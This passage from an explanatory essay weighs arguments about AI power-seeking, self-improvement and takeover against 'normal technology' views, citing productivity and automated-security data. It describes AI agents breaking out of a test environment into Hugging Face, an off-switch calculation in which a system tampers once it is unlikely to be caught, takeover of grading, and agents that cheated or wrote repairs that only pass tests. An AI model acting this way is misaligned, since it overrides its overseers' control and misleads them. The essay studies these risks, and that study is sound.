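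The argument also reached the newspapers. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 headline in which IBM's experts promise that electronic brains will not take over the world. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, commenting on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and described the later Wiener as almost paranoid about automation. He preferred the Wiener of the early 1950s, who had written that machines have no will of their own and are dangerous because they embody human stupidity.

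Samuel was right about the will, since his program had none and no result since then has required one to explain it. Events in his lifetime also supported him. But his claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in was less reassuring than he thought. He had put in a rule for adjusting the weights, but he could not have written down beforehand the weights the program used to beat him. Developers of modern models likewise cannot write down in advance the weights that their training rules will produce.

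Wiener was right about speed and about literal goals, and neither point depends on a machine having a will. His comparison of machines to slaves is weaker. He argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman masters. But becoming clever does not by itself give a machine the wishes of its own that a slave has as a person. Wiener also did not explain why a machine that follows its goals literally would do damage on a much larger scale than his bottle factory, which ruins one owner.

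### Why almost any goal might favour seeking power

Later writers filled that gap with an idea close to Samuel's "subsidiary intentions". The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it, most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will pursue goals, and will choose their actions for the long-term results.
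2. More resources and abilities help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on.
3. Such a system will therefore tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its final goal is, unless something in its goal or its surroundings prevents this.
4. People hold most of the resources, and they control the off switch.
5. Conclusion: a system that is capable enough will tend to take control away from people.

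Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. He argued that, unless it was carefully designed, it would resist being switched off and would break into other computers, because both would help it win more games. Bostrom added that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, and would not necessarily give up a foolish one. His best-known example is an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

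A small calculation shows how the second and third steps work, and where they can fail. Suppose a system, whatever its task, has an 80 per cent chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that people switch it off first. It finishes 72 per cent of the time if it leaves the switch alone, and 80 per cent of the time if it secretly disables the switch.

Now suppose that people might catch the system tampering with the switch, and would then stop it for good. If they catch it 20 per cent of the time, tampering lowers its chance of finishing to 64 per cent, so it does better by leaving the switch alone. With the same goal, the system has a reason to cooperate as long as its chance of being caught is above 10 per cent, and loses that reason once it hides well enough to bring the chance below that.

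The calculation assumes that only finishing the task affects the system's choice. The result changes if training has also given the system a strong enough tendency to leave the switch alone. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the argument as conditional. Resources and continued operation can become useful to some systems under some constraints, but it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

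The second step is much stronger for some goals than for others. A system that has to translate one page gains almost nothing from a second data centre, but one that has to earn as much money as possible can always use another. The first step is a prediction about what companies will build. The argument is about systems that consistently pursue a single goal, which a trained model does not necessarily do.

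### The Hugging Face incident

For years the evidence for power-seeking came mostly from thought experiments and small laboratory tests. In July 2026 an example occurred by accident while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents in what it believed was a closed environment. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes how agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found ways to communicate and coordinate. They broke into Hugging Face, an online hub where people share AI models and tools, and into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI did not notice any of this until Hugging Face told it.

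Mounk describes the agents as searching for solutions to their test problems and for other hints on how to do well. On that account, their motive was to get a good result on the test. "Motive" here means the best explanation of what the agents did and wrote, and does not imply that they had feelings about it.

The incident fits power-seeking best, because the agents took access that nobody had given them and used it as a means to something else. Literal harm is also part of the explanation, since OpenAI wanted to measure skill and the agents apparently pursued the score. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents revolted or that hostile people directed the attack. The agents did not have to improve themselves to do this, so a company that never attempts recursive self-improvement could have the same problem.

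How worrying the incident is depends on what might have happened next. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argue that it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would and ended with the agents in control of the computers that ran their test. They say it differed mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

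Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that if training rewards high scores and a task is hard enough, the surest way for a more capable agent to score well may be to seize control of the grading. It would then have to stop people from taking that control back. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, accepts this reasoning but lists milder outcomes. The agent might get its score and do nothing more, the risks might deter it, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. He suspects that many people don't believe such an incident could escalate.

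In his interview with Mounk, Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, says that human extinction through AI, like an alien invasion, is possible but not worth planning for. He considers it a made-up risk that people take seriously because of films, and contrasts it with biological and nuclear war. His description is fair for a machine revolt, but it is harder to apply to power-seeking now that there is a real case of it. Kaplan is still right that breaking into a company is very far from wiping out humanity.

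### What self-improvement would add

None of the four meanings strictly requires self-improvement, but self-improvement could make three of them more dangerous. The simplest reason is that agents would become more capable, so in the off-switch example people would catch them less often. People would also have less time to notice faults. In the fastest case in the simple model of research, the tenth doubling takes about eight days, so by the end of a month-long safety test, the system being tested would no longer exist.

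People might also stop understanding the work. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow. Companies would then need AI systems to check other AI systems, some of which might be able to hide what they were doing. This is Wiener's problem of two time scales, except that the machine now also writes the reports its owner relies on.

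Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand and interrupt them. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control, but they warn that neither has an agreed unit of measurement and that a wider gap does not prove that control has failed. Self-improvement could also strengthen control if the improved systems were honest and worked on oversight.

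Goals might also shift between generations. Each new model goes through its own training, and a small mistake in one generation could carry over into how it trains the next. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of ending up with the goal its designer intended, the chance that ten in a row do so is only about 60 per cent. That assumes nobody corrects mistakes along the way. Checks between generations would improve the odds, if people had time to make them. thezvi expects that AI systems that took over all the research would probably produce increasingly misaligned successors.

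Omohundro's argument suggests instead that a system pursuing a goal would usually want its successor to have the same goal, since otherwise the successor would not help to achieve it. Like AI companies now, it would therefore need to make sure that a more capable system does what its maker intended. If it couldn't, it would have a reason not to build the successor. This could slow an intelligence explosion or reduce the drift. But if the goal had already gone wrong, the system would try to stop people from fixing it.

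### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks stories like the one about paperclips confuse intelligence with a desire for power. He repeated this in a September 2026 open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, which IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险* summarises. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument from evolution in 2019. They argued that people and other social animals compete for dominance because it helped their ancestors leave more offspring. AI systems lack that history, so in their view they have no reason to seek dominance.

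This is a good answer to the fear of revolt, but not to the argument from resources, which doesn't depend on a drive to dominate. A system could disable its off switch simply because this raises its chance of finishing a task. To rebut that argument, a critic would have to show that AI systems will not pursue their goals that single-mindedly, or that developers can reliably train them to respect limits. Both are engineering questions that arguments about evolution can't settle.

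Pinker's practical position is closer to the worriers' than his tone suggests. He takes the risk of AI agents without proper constraints seriously, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and he calls for careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. He also admits that he underestimated language models and did not expect AI companies to be so reckless. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and wants an international agreement to slow AI down, so they still disagree about how much caution is enough.

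Pinker also objects on the grounds of ability. Like Chollet, he thinks any intelligent system is good at only some problems, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of GPT models has been better than the last at a wide range of tasks, and that nobody has a convincing reason why this should stop just short of human ability. He also cites studies that find a general factor of intelligence in rats and primates. His reply is persuasive about the trend, but Pinker's point about experiments still matters, because a system that had never tried to take over a country would have to get many things right the first time.

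Bishop goes further than Pinker and denies that computers can have goals. He argues that they lack consciousness and understanding, so any goal a robot seems to pursue is really its designer's, and the robot would have no basis for a revolt. His argument is close to Samuel's and has the same limit. The July agents broke into a company whether or not they understood what they were doing. Bishop still fears autonomous weapons, precisely because they are stupid. He imagines robot armies on the border between North and South Korea turning a minor incursion into a confrontation that could go nuclear, much as the pricing programs drove up the price of the book.

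### AI as a set of services

Eric Drexler, who also made the case for deep automation in factories, questions the first step of the argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each of which would do a bounded job with a limited budget and then stop. One might translate documents while another designed circuits.

AI research could work the same way. One service would propose new algorithms, others would test them and train new models, and people would decide what to deploy. AI would then improve AI, possibly very fast, without any single system rewriting itself or keeping a goal after its job was done. If Drexler is right, people could have an intelligence explosion without the danger of power-seeking.

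One common reply is that customers want agents that can work for days on vague instructions, so companies will build them even if services would be safer. Developments over the last two years support this. The other is that a large enough collection of services might behave like an agent with goals that nobody chose.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were working on a test with a definite end, the kind of bounded task that Drexler recommends, and they still took what they had no permission to take. A short task evidently does not rule out power-seeking when a good score is hard to get. But Drexler's services would also have limits on their resources and on whom they could communicate with. OpenAI intended such limits but failed to enforce them, so the incident leaves open whether better limits would hold.

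### Machines that still need people

AI systems also depend on people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken parts. No production system yet comes close to making all its own parts, so a machine that killed everyone would soon stop working. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI system would suddenly exterminate people in the next few years, at least if it plans ahead well enough to try to keep itself running.

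Machines' need for human workers is a weaker argument against people losing control. A system that needs workers could pay, persuade or deceive them, and Butler already expected machines to look after people for the sake of their labour. Christiano and Wiblin say AI systems might have an advantage in hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. The protection would also fade as robots took over physical work, though forecasts of an industrial explosion suggest this would take years from today's starting point.

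People can depend on machines too. A country that runs its hospitals and power grid with AI can't switch the AI off without hurting people. According to BetaKit, Christiano thinks it is risky to give up AI while rivals keep theirs. He also thinks a shutdown would require many people to agree, and that the AI systems might disrupt that agreement.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which it can't recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but lose all real influence over their future. Extinction needs the most explaining, because people live all over the world and some could adapt to almost any disaster. This objection counts against extinction and collapse, since machines that need human workers have a reason to avoid both, but needing workers doesn't give them a reason to leave people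 in charge.

### Christiano's forecast

Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers. He runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but speaks only for himself. In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military.

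He has given several figures, which are easy to confuse because they depend on different conditions. The September figure comes from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), the two for the next year come from Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), and the last comes from the lectures.

| Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
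| Catastrophic loss of control within three years (given in September) | None reported | 15 per cent |
| AI takeover within a year | None | Nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent |
| Superintelligence within a year | Nobody slows down | About one in three |
| AI takeover | Companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About one in two |

Two recent developments changed his mind about speed. One was the run of mathematical results in the autumn. He thinks machine learning research could have a similar run, although it is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power. The other was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. thezvi reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to the same finding by moving his median date for an AI system that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

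Christiano says his numbers are his own opinion and are not based on a model or a set of past cases. The step from METR's finding to superintelligence within a year is large, because progress can be faster without continuing to speed up. His estimate of takeover also depends on judgements about whether training would produce power-seeking and whether governments could stop it.

Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the press treats people who build AI as the natural experts on whether it will kill everyone, and gives critics much less attention. The objection has some force here. Christiano knows a great deal about how models learn to cheat, but a takeover would also depend on politics, armies and supply chains.

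The most useful dissent comes from thezvi, who shares most of the same assumptions. He agrees that superintelligence could arrive in 2027 and that nobody has a plan for making it safe. But he thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He calls a loss of control that year realistic but unlikely, and points out that small changes in an accelerating trend can move its end point by years.

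Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, disagrees more deeply. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* cites his earlier view that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but there is no credible scenario in which it wipes out humanity in the near term. Both he and Christiano could be right, because Marcus was talking about extinction and Christiano about takeover, which people might survive.

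## The argument from everyday machine learning

Talk of an AI takeover sounds far-fetched to someone whose main experience of machine learning is a spam filter. Email services, banks, film sites and translation apps have relied on machine learning for years without any sign of a rebellion. Many people conclude that the fear of self-improving machines is misplaced. In steps, they reason as follows:

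1. People use machine learning every day to filter spam, recommend films, catch card fraud and translate text.
2. These systems have not turned on the people who use them.
3. Self-improving machines would be more of the same technology.
4. Conclusion: there is no good reason to fear that self-improving machines will turn on people.

Machine learning is clearly in daily use. The argument is weak where it moves from today's familiar systems to self-improving ones, because people have everyday experience only with the former. The claim that ordinary systems have not turned against anyone also needs qualification.

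### Harm without a revolt

Ordinary machine-learning systems have hurt people without revolting, by doing exactly what their makers trained them to do. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on software that American health systems used to find the patients with the greatest health needs and offer them extra care. The developers had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

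The software did not seek power and could not improve itself. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who are the best-known defenders of treating AI as an ordinary technology, don't assume that familiar systems are harmless. In 2024 they asked whether the algorithm that matches donated livers to patients in the UK systematically excludes younger people.

### AI as normal technology

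Narayanan and Kapoor made a much more careful version of the everyday argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

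Their case relies on how slowly powerful technologies change the world, which is stronger evidence than the harmlessness of spam filters. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, some people start using the products, and finally organisations change how they work. He expects the last stage to take decades.

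His main example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the steam equipment with electric equipment and changing nothing else, which did not work. The benefits came when they used electricity to supply power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways to train and hire workers.

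People have also been slow to use AI that is already available. O'Reilly cites Sam Altman's 2025 figures on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users, and 7 per cent of paying users, had been using them on a given day.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, adds a more general reason for doubt. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and it is an extraordinary claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history will start within a few years. Williams is sympathetic to this argument but thinks it can show, at most, that AI will advance more slowly and unevenly than believers expect, not that they are wrong about the direction. He also gives an example of such caution failing. In 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at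 the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

Narayanan has become more guarded about self-improvement. O'Reilly quotes him as saying in 2025 that he and Kapoor did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to slow adoption. In the 2026 keynote he said that their framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He added that he was not very worried about this, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

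Narayanan went further in September 2026, when he commented on an Anthropic chart of how much research work the company hands to AI. He warned against confusing the delegation of tasks with an intelligence explosion, since several large steps lie between them. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, while people keep the work between tasks that is hard to put into words. He considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. He thinks control could break down with "full" recursive self-improvement, and he would rather regulate that than the amount of computing power companies use.

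Arvind Narayanan, the most careful defender of the everyday view, makes an exception for the case that worries people. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he also calls existential threats a valid worry, though he expects AI's large effects to take decades.

Slow adoption does not protect against misuse either. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same applies to an agent that breaks into a company during a test.

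### Fixed objectives and constant upkeep

The everyday argument is right about the systems it covers. A spam filter scores each message by how likely it is to be spam, and the email service moves high-scoring messages to a separate folder. People chose that objective, and the filter cannot change it. When users report a message as spam, engineers can use it as a new example to retrain the filter before they test and release the next version.

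A spam filter gets worse when people stop maintaining it, because spammers keep changing their wording until their messages get through. Card thieves likewise change their habits to avoid fraud checks, and a translation model doesn't know slang that appeared after its training. An intelligence explosion requires a system that gets better when people leave it alone.

Recommendation systems are a partial exception. The films a site recommends affect what people watch, and the site then trains its next model on what they watched. This feedback can change people's viewing habits a great deal, but it does not make the system better at designing recommendation systems.

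A system that teaches itself can still stay within limits that people set. Klainerman gives the example of AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go. People designed its learning method, and that method stayed the same as its play improved.

### Tools that help build better tools

Some ordinary tools help make better versions of themselves. A compiler, for example, translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so it can translate its own code.

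Suppose engineers improve a compiler so that every program it translates runs 10 per cent faster. They use the old compiler to build the new one, then use the new one to build itself again. Because the compiler is also a program, this second build makes it run 10 per cent faster too. A third build gains nothing and produces an identical program, because speeding up the compiler doesn't add new ways to make programs faster. The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, uses this as a test by building the compiler three times and checking that the last two versions match.

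The loop between chips and the software that designs them is longer. Engineers depend on the software because they could not place billions of transistors by hand. The loop has operated for decades, with fast progress but no runaway growth, because people still had to supply the new ideas.

The program EURISKO came closer to improving its own methods in the early 1980s. *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, an essay from 2007, describes it as a set of rules of thumb, some of which it used to create and modify others. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, gave it the rules of a science-fiction war game, and it designed fleets and tested them in simulated battles. It won a tournament, then won the next one even though the organisers had changed the game's rules shortly beforehand. But Lenat had helped it revise its rules of thumb, and its success did not start a runaway process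 of self-improvement.

The closest modern case is AlphaEvolve, which helps improve the training of the model it runs on. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the system had made an important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a way to schedule jobs in data centres that recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power.

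Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to train GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Matching that pace of progress would take more than ninety separate savings of 1 per cent every year, so in 2025 the loop existed but contributed little.

*Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls such cases weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. The author knows of no historical case of strong recursion, and notes that even people don't design their children's brains.

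The essay treats METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before as evidence of weak recursion, since people probably specified most of the tasks. That reading is reasonable, but it limits what the history of tools can prove. Centuries of weak recursion show that a technology can help build itself while people stay in charge, but not what happens under strong recursion. The essay also predicts that weak recursion alone could make AI progress faster over the next year than ever before, with greater risks in fields such as biomedicine and cryptography.

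### What a clean record can prove

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much reassurance a clean record provides. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were so high that this chance was below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising. The highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible is therefore the one that solves

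(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For large *n*, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about three in 1,000. After a million trials without one, it is below about three in a million. At that rate, an email service that handled a billion messages a day could still have 3,000 failures a day.

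The rule also requires independent trials, which everyday use often does not provide. A filter with a bug that first appears on 1 January 2030 could handle billions of messages without trouble before then, and fail on every message from that date on.

Most importantly, the rule applies only to further trials of the same kind. A million safe bicycle trips do not give an upper limit on how often aircraft crash. The spam filter's record is even less informative about power-seeking, because a filter can only produce a score and could not take over a server however badly it was built.

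Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that highly capable agents would seek power. A million spam-filter decisions without a takeover should not change that estimate, because the filter's record would look the same whether or not such agents seek power.

Agents have already failed, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so a rule for trials with no failures doesn't apply to them as a group. A single new agent might pass every test, but companies release new models every few months, and one model's clean record doesn't automatically apply to the next.

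Test results also depend on the conditions of the tests. In the earlier off-switch example, the system had a reason to leave the switch alone as long as its chance of being caught was above 10 per cent. Suppose its makers ran a million tests in which that chance was 20 per cent. If the system acted only on that reasoning, it would never tamper with the switch, and its makers would use the rule of three to put the rate of tampering below three in a million. If a later version could reduce the chance of being caught to 5 per cent, it might tamper every time.

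### A spam filter and an agent with tools

Spam filters and agents can both come from machine learning, but they have little else in common:

| Feature | Spam filter | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A score for one message | A series of actions, such as running programs |
| Objective | To tell spam from wanted mail | Whatever the user asks for, often in vague terms |
| Length of a job | A fraction of a second | Minutes to days |
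| Planning | None | Chooses each step after seeing the result of the last |
| Access | The message and details about it | Files, accounts and networks, including any it breaks into |
| Effect on its own software | None | Can edit its own harness and help build later models |
| Typical serious mistake | An important email goes missing | Deleted files or a break-in |
| How people find out | They look in the spam folder | They check the agent's logs, or a victim complains |

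Power-seeking requires the ability to make plans and act on them, which agents have to some degree and spam filters lack. Anthropic says its coding agents became able to write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time.

Agents can also work for much longer than they could a few years ago. In May 2026, Google claimed that a few dozen agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, at a cost of $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with several colleagues, criticised the claim on several grounds. The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and the agents might have copied existing code, since simple operating systems are a common student project. Google had not released the code or logs that would help to show whether they had. But the critics accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods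 with little or no help.

Google also disclosed that its agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run and that it had then added measures to prevent this. A spam filter can learn a misleading shortcut during training, such as treating every message with the word "free" as spam, but it can't search for shortcuts while it works.

Two systems trained by the same method aren't necessarily equally safe, so the good record of spam filters is no reason to trust agents. This doesn't show that agents will seize power, but people would need evidence about the agents themselves before trusting them.

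### What daily use of agents has done to output

Software developers now use agents every day, so their work is better evidence than spam filters of whether AI tools lead to runaway production. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technical chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect.

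At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase came from AI. When they compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in the same month, they found that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. They consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use.

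The gains were also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the company's main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Developers who started using AI made about 44 per cent more pull requests in newer parts of the company's software, but only about 12 per cent more in the oldest parts, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

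More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The gains shrank at almost every step from writing code to releasing a product:

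| Measure of output | Level after adopting all the AI tools studied (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps on four large marketplaces had generally risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had not yet found them.

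Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work later in the process. With that value and equal weights on both inputs, unlimited code could raise the output of a single stage by only about 26 per cent. The actual weights may differ, and real software goes through several stages, but the example shows how a 17-fold increase in code can lead to so few extra releases.

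These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well. Even when AI writes most of the code, as it did at He and colleagues' company by April 2026, the effect on finished products has been modest. But the results come from production in which people still do essential work, so they can't show what would happen if AI took over that work too. Demirer and colleagues' data also leave out software that companies build only for their own use, which includes most of what an AI laboratory writes for its research.

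People were already reviewing less of the code at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not undo changes more often, so quality did not obviously drop, though this measure would miss problems that take longer to appear. Narayanan relies on human checks like these to keep people in control of AI, and this company reduced them within a year of setting a target for output.

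## What automated security does, and what it leaves to people

AI has increased the output of security work much more visibly than it has increased software releases. Defenders look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make software do what its owner forbids, and try to repair them before an attacker finds them. Their work has seven steps, and machines have taken over some much more than others:

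| Step | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vulnerability | Search code and try inputs with little help | Choose what to search and pay for it |
| Confirm it | Produce an input that makes the program crash | Check findings that cause no crash |
| Judge its importance | Suggest a severity rating | Correct the rating, knowing how people use the software |
| Write a repair | Draft one, often within an hour | Review it and accept or reject it |
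| Test the repair | Rebuild the program and run its tests | Look for mistakes the tests don't cover |
| Install it everywhere | Update many phones and browsers automatically | Schedule updates for systems that can't easily stop |
| Watch for intrusions | Flag unusual activity | Decide whether an alarm is real and what to shut down |

### Why finding flaws suits automation

A program that crashes on some input has a fault, which may also be a vulnerability. Software that searches for such faults can detect a crash automatically, as it would a failed test. A failed attempt to cause a crash takes almost no time or computing power, and a defender can run copies of the search software on thousands of computers at once.

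Defenders used fuzzers long before language models existed. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. Fuzzers struggle when inputs must follow strict rules, such as the format of a PDF file, because random changes usually break the rules. A language model can infer the rules from the code and generate inputs that follow them.

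Some vulnerabilities cause no crash. A website that shows one customer's records to another may otherwise work normally. Models can find such flaws by reading the code, but somebody then has to check their findings.

Searching code for security flaws with AI has become cheap. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a trial in which teams from nine British government organisations used AI models to scan their public code for a month. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each. Some were critical, and the organisations repaired all of those. Others were weaknesses that staff already knew about and had guarded against. One team had six AI agents challenge each other's conclusions about each possible flaw, and a person still checked every line of the result.

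### DARPA's two competitions

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has twice tested whether machines can do this work alone. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, autonomous systems that did not use language models attacked each other's programs and defended their own. The programs were written for the contest and ran on a special operating system.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition held from 2023 to 2025 that used real open-source software. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted flaws in the software, most of them based on past ones but newly written so that the models could not have seen them in training.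 Teams earned points for proving that a flaw existed, usually with an input that caused a crash, and more points for repairing it.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 repairs for them. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws, 12 of them repaired.

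DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That is not the cost of repairing a flaw, because a task in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* can be a proof, a repair, a verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle that links them. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired and each of their 11 repairs for real flaws. A single system might have done it for less, since the seven teams often repaired the same flaws, but the total leaves out two years of engineers' pay.

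Not all of the planted flaws were hard to find. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that gain to language models.

Scores in the final depended heavily on reliability. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a system that reliably applied only the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

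The finalists then turned to software in everyday use and could earn prize money for flaws they found and helped repair. They had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This time they had to work with the people who maintain the software.

### Repairs that pass the tests

A repair has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. A computer can rebuild the program, confirm that the old input no longer crashes it, and run the program's own tests. Those checks miss many bad repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simple repair agents and had two people review every repair that passed. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 repairs (38 per cent) from one agent and 26 of 57 (46 per cent) from the other.

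Many of the bad repairs removed the symptom and left the cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the error that kept it running. Another repair stopped an image program from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Depending on the team, between 23 and 100 per cent of the finalists' own repairs were correct.

Both simple agents used a model from February 2025, and newer models may do better, but the problem remains. In a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, researchers report that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing code changes that recent AI agents wrote for a well-known programming benchmark.

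In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the two agents used $341 worth of language-model time to write their repairs, but people needed two working weeks to check them.

### The rise in reported flaws

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) asks whether AI has changed the overall pace of discovery, whoever gets the credit. The August note collects public records from security, mathematics and software optimisation, and looks for a change around January 2026. The sharpest rise was in vulnerabilities. In the table, the yearly rate assumes that the rest of 2026 continues at the same pace:

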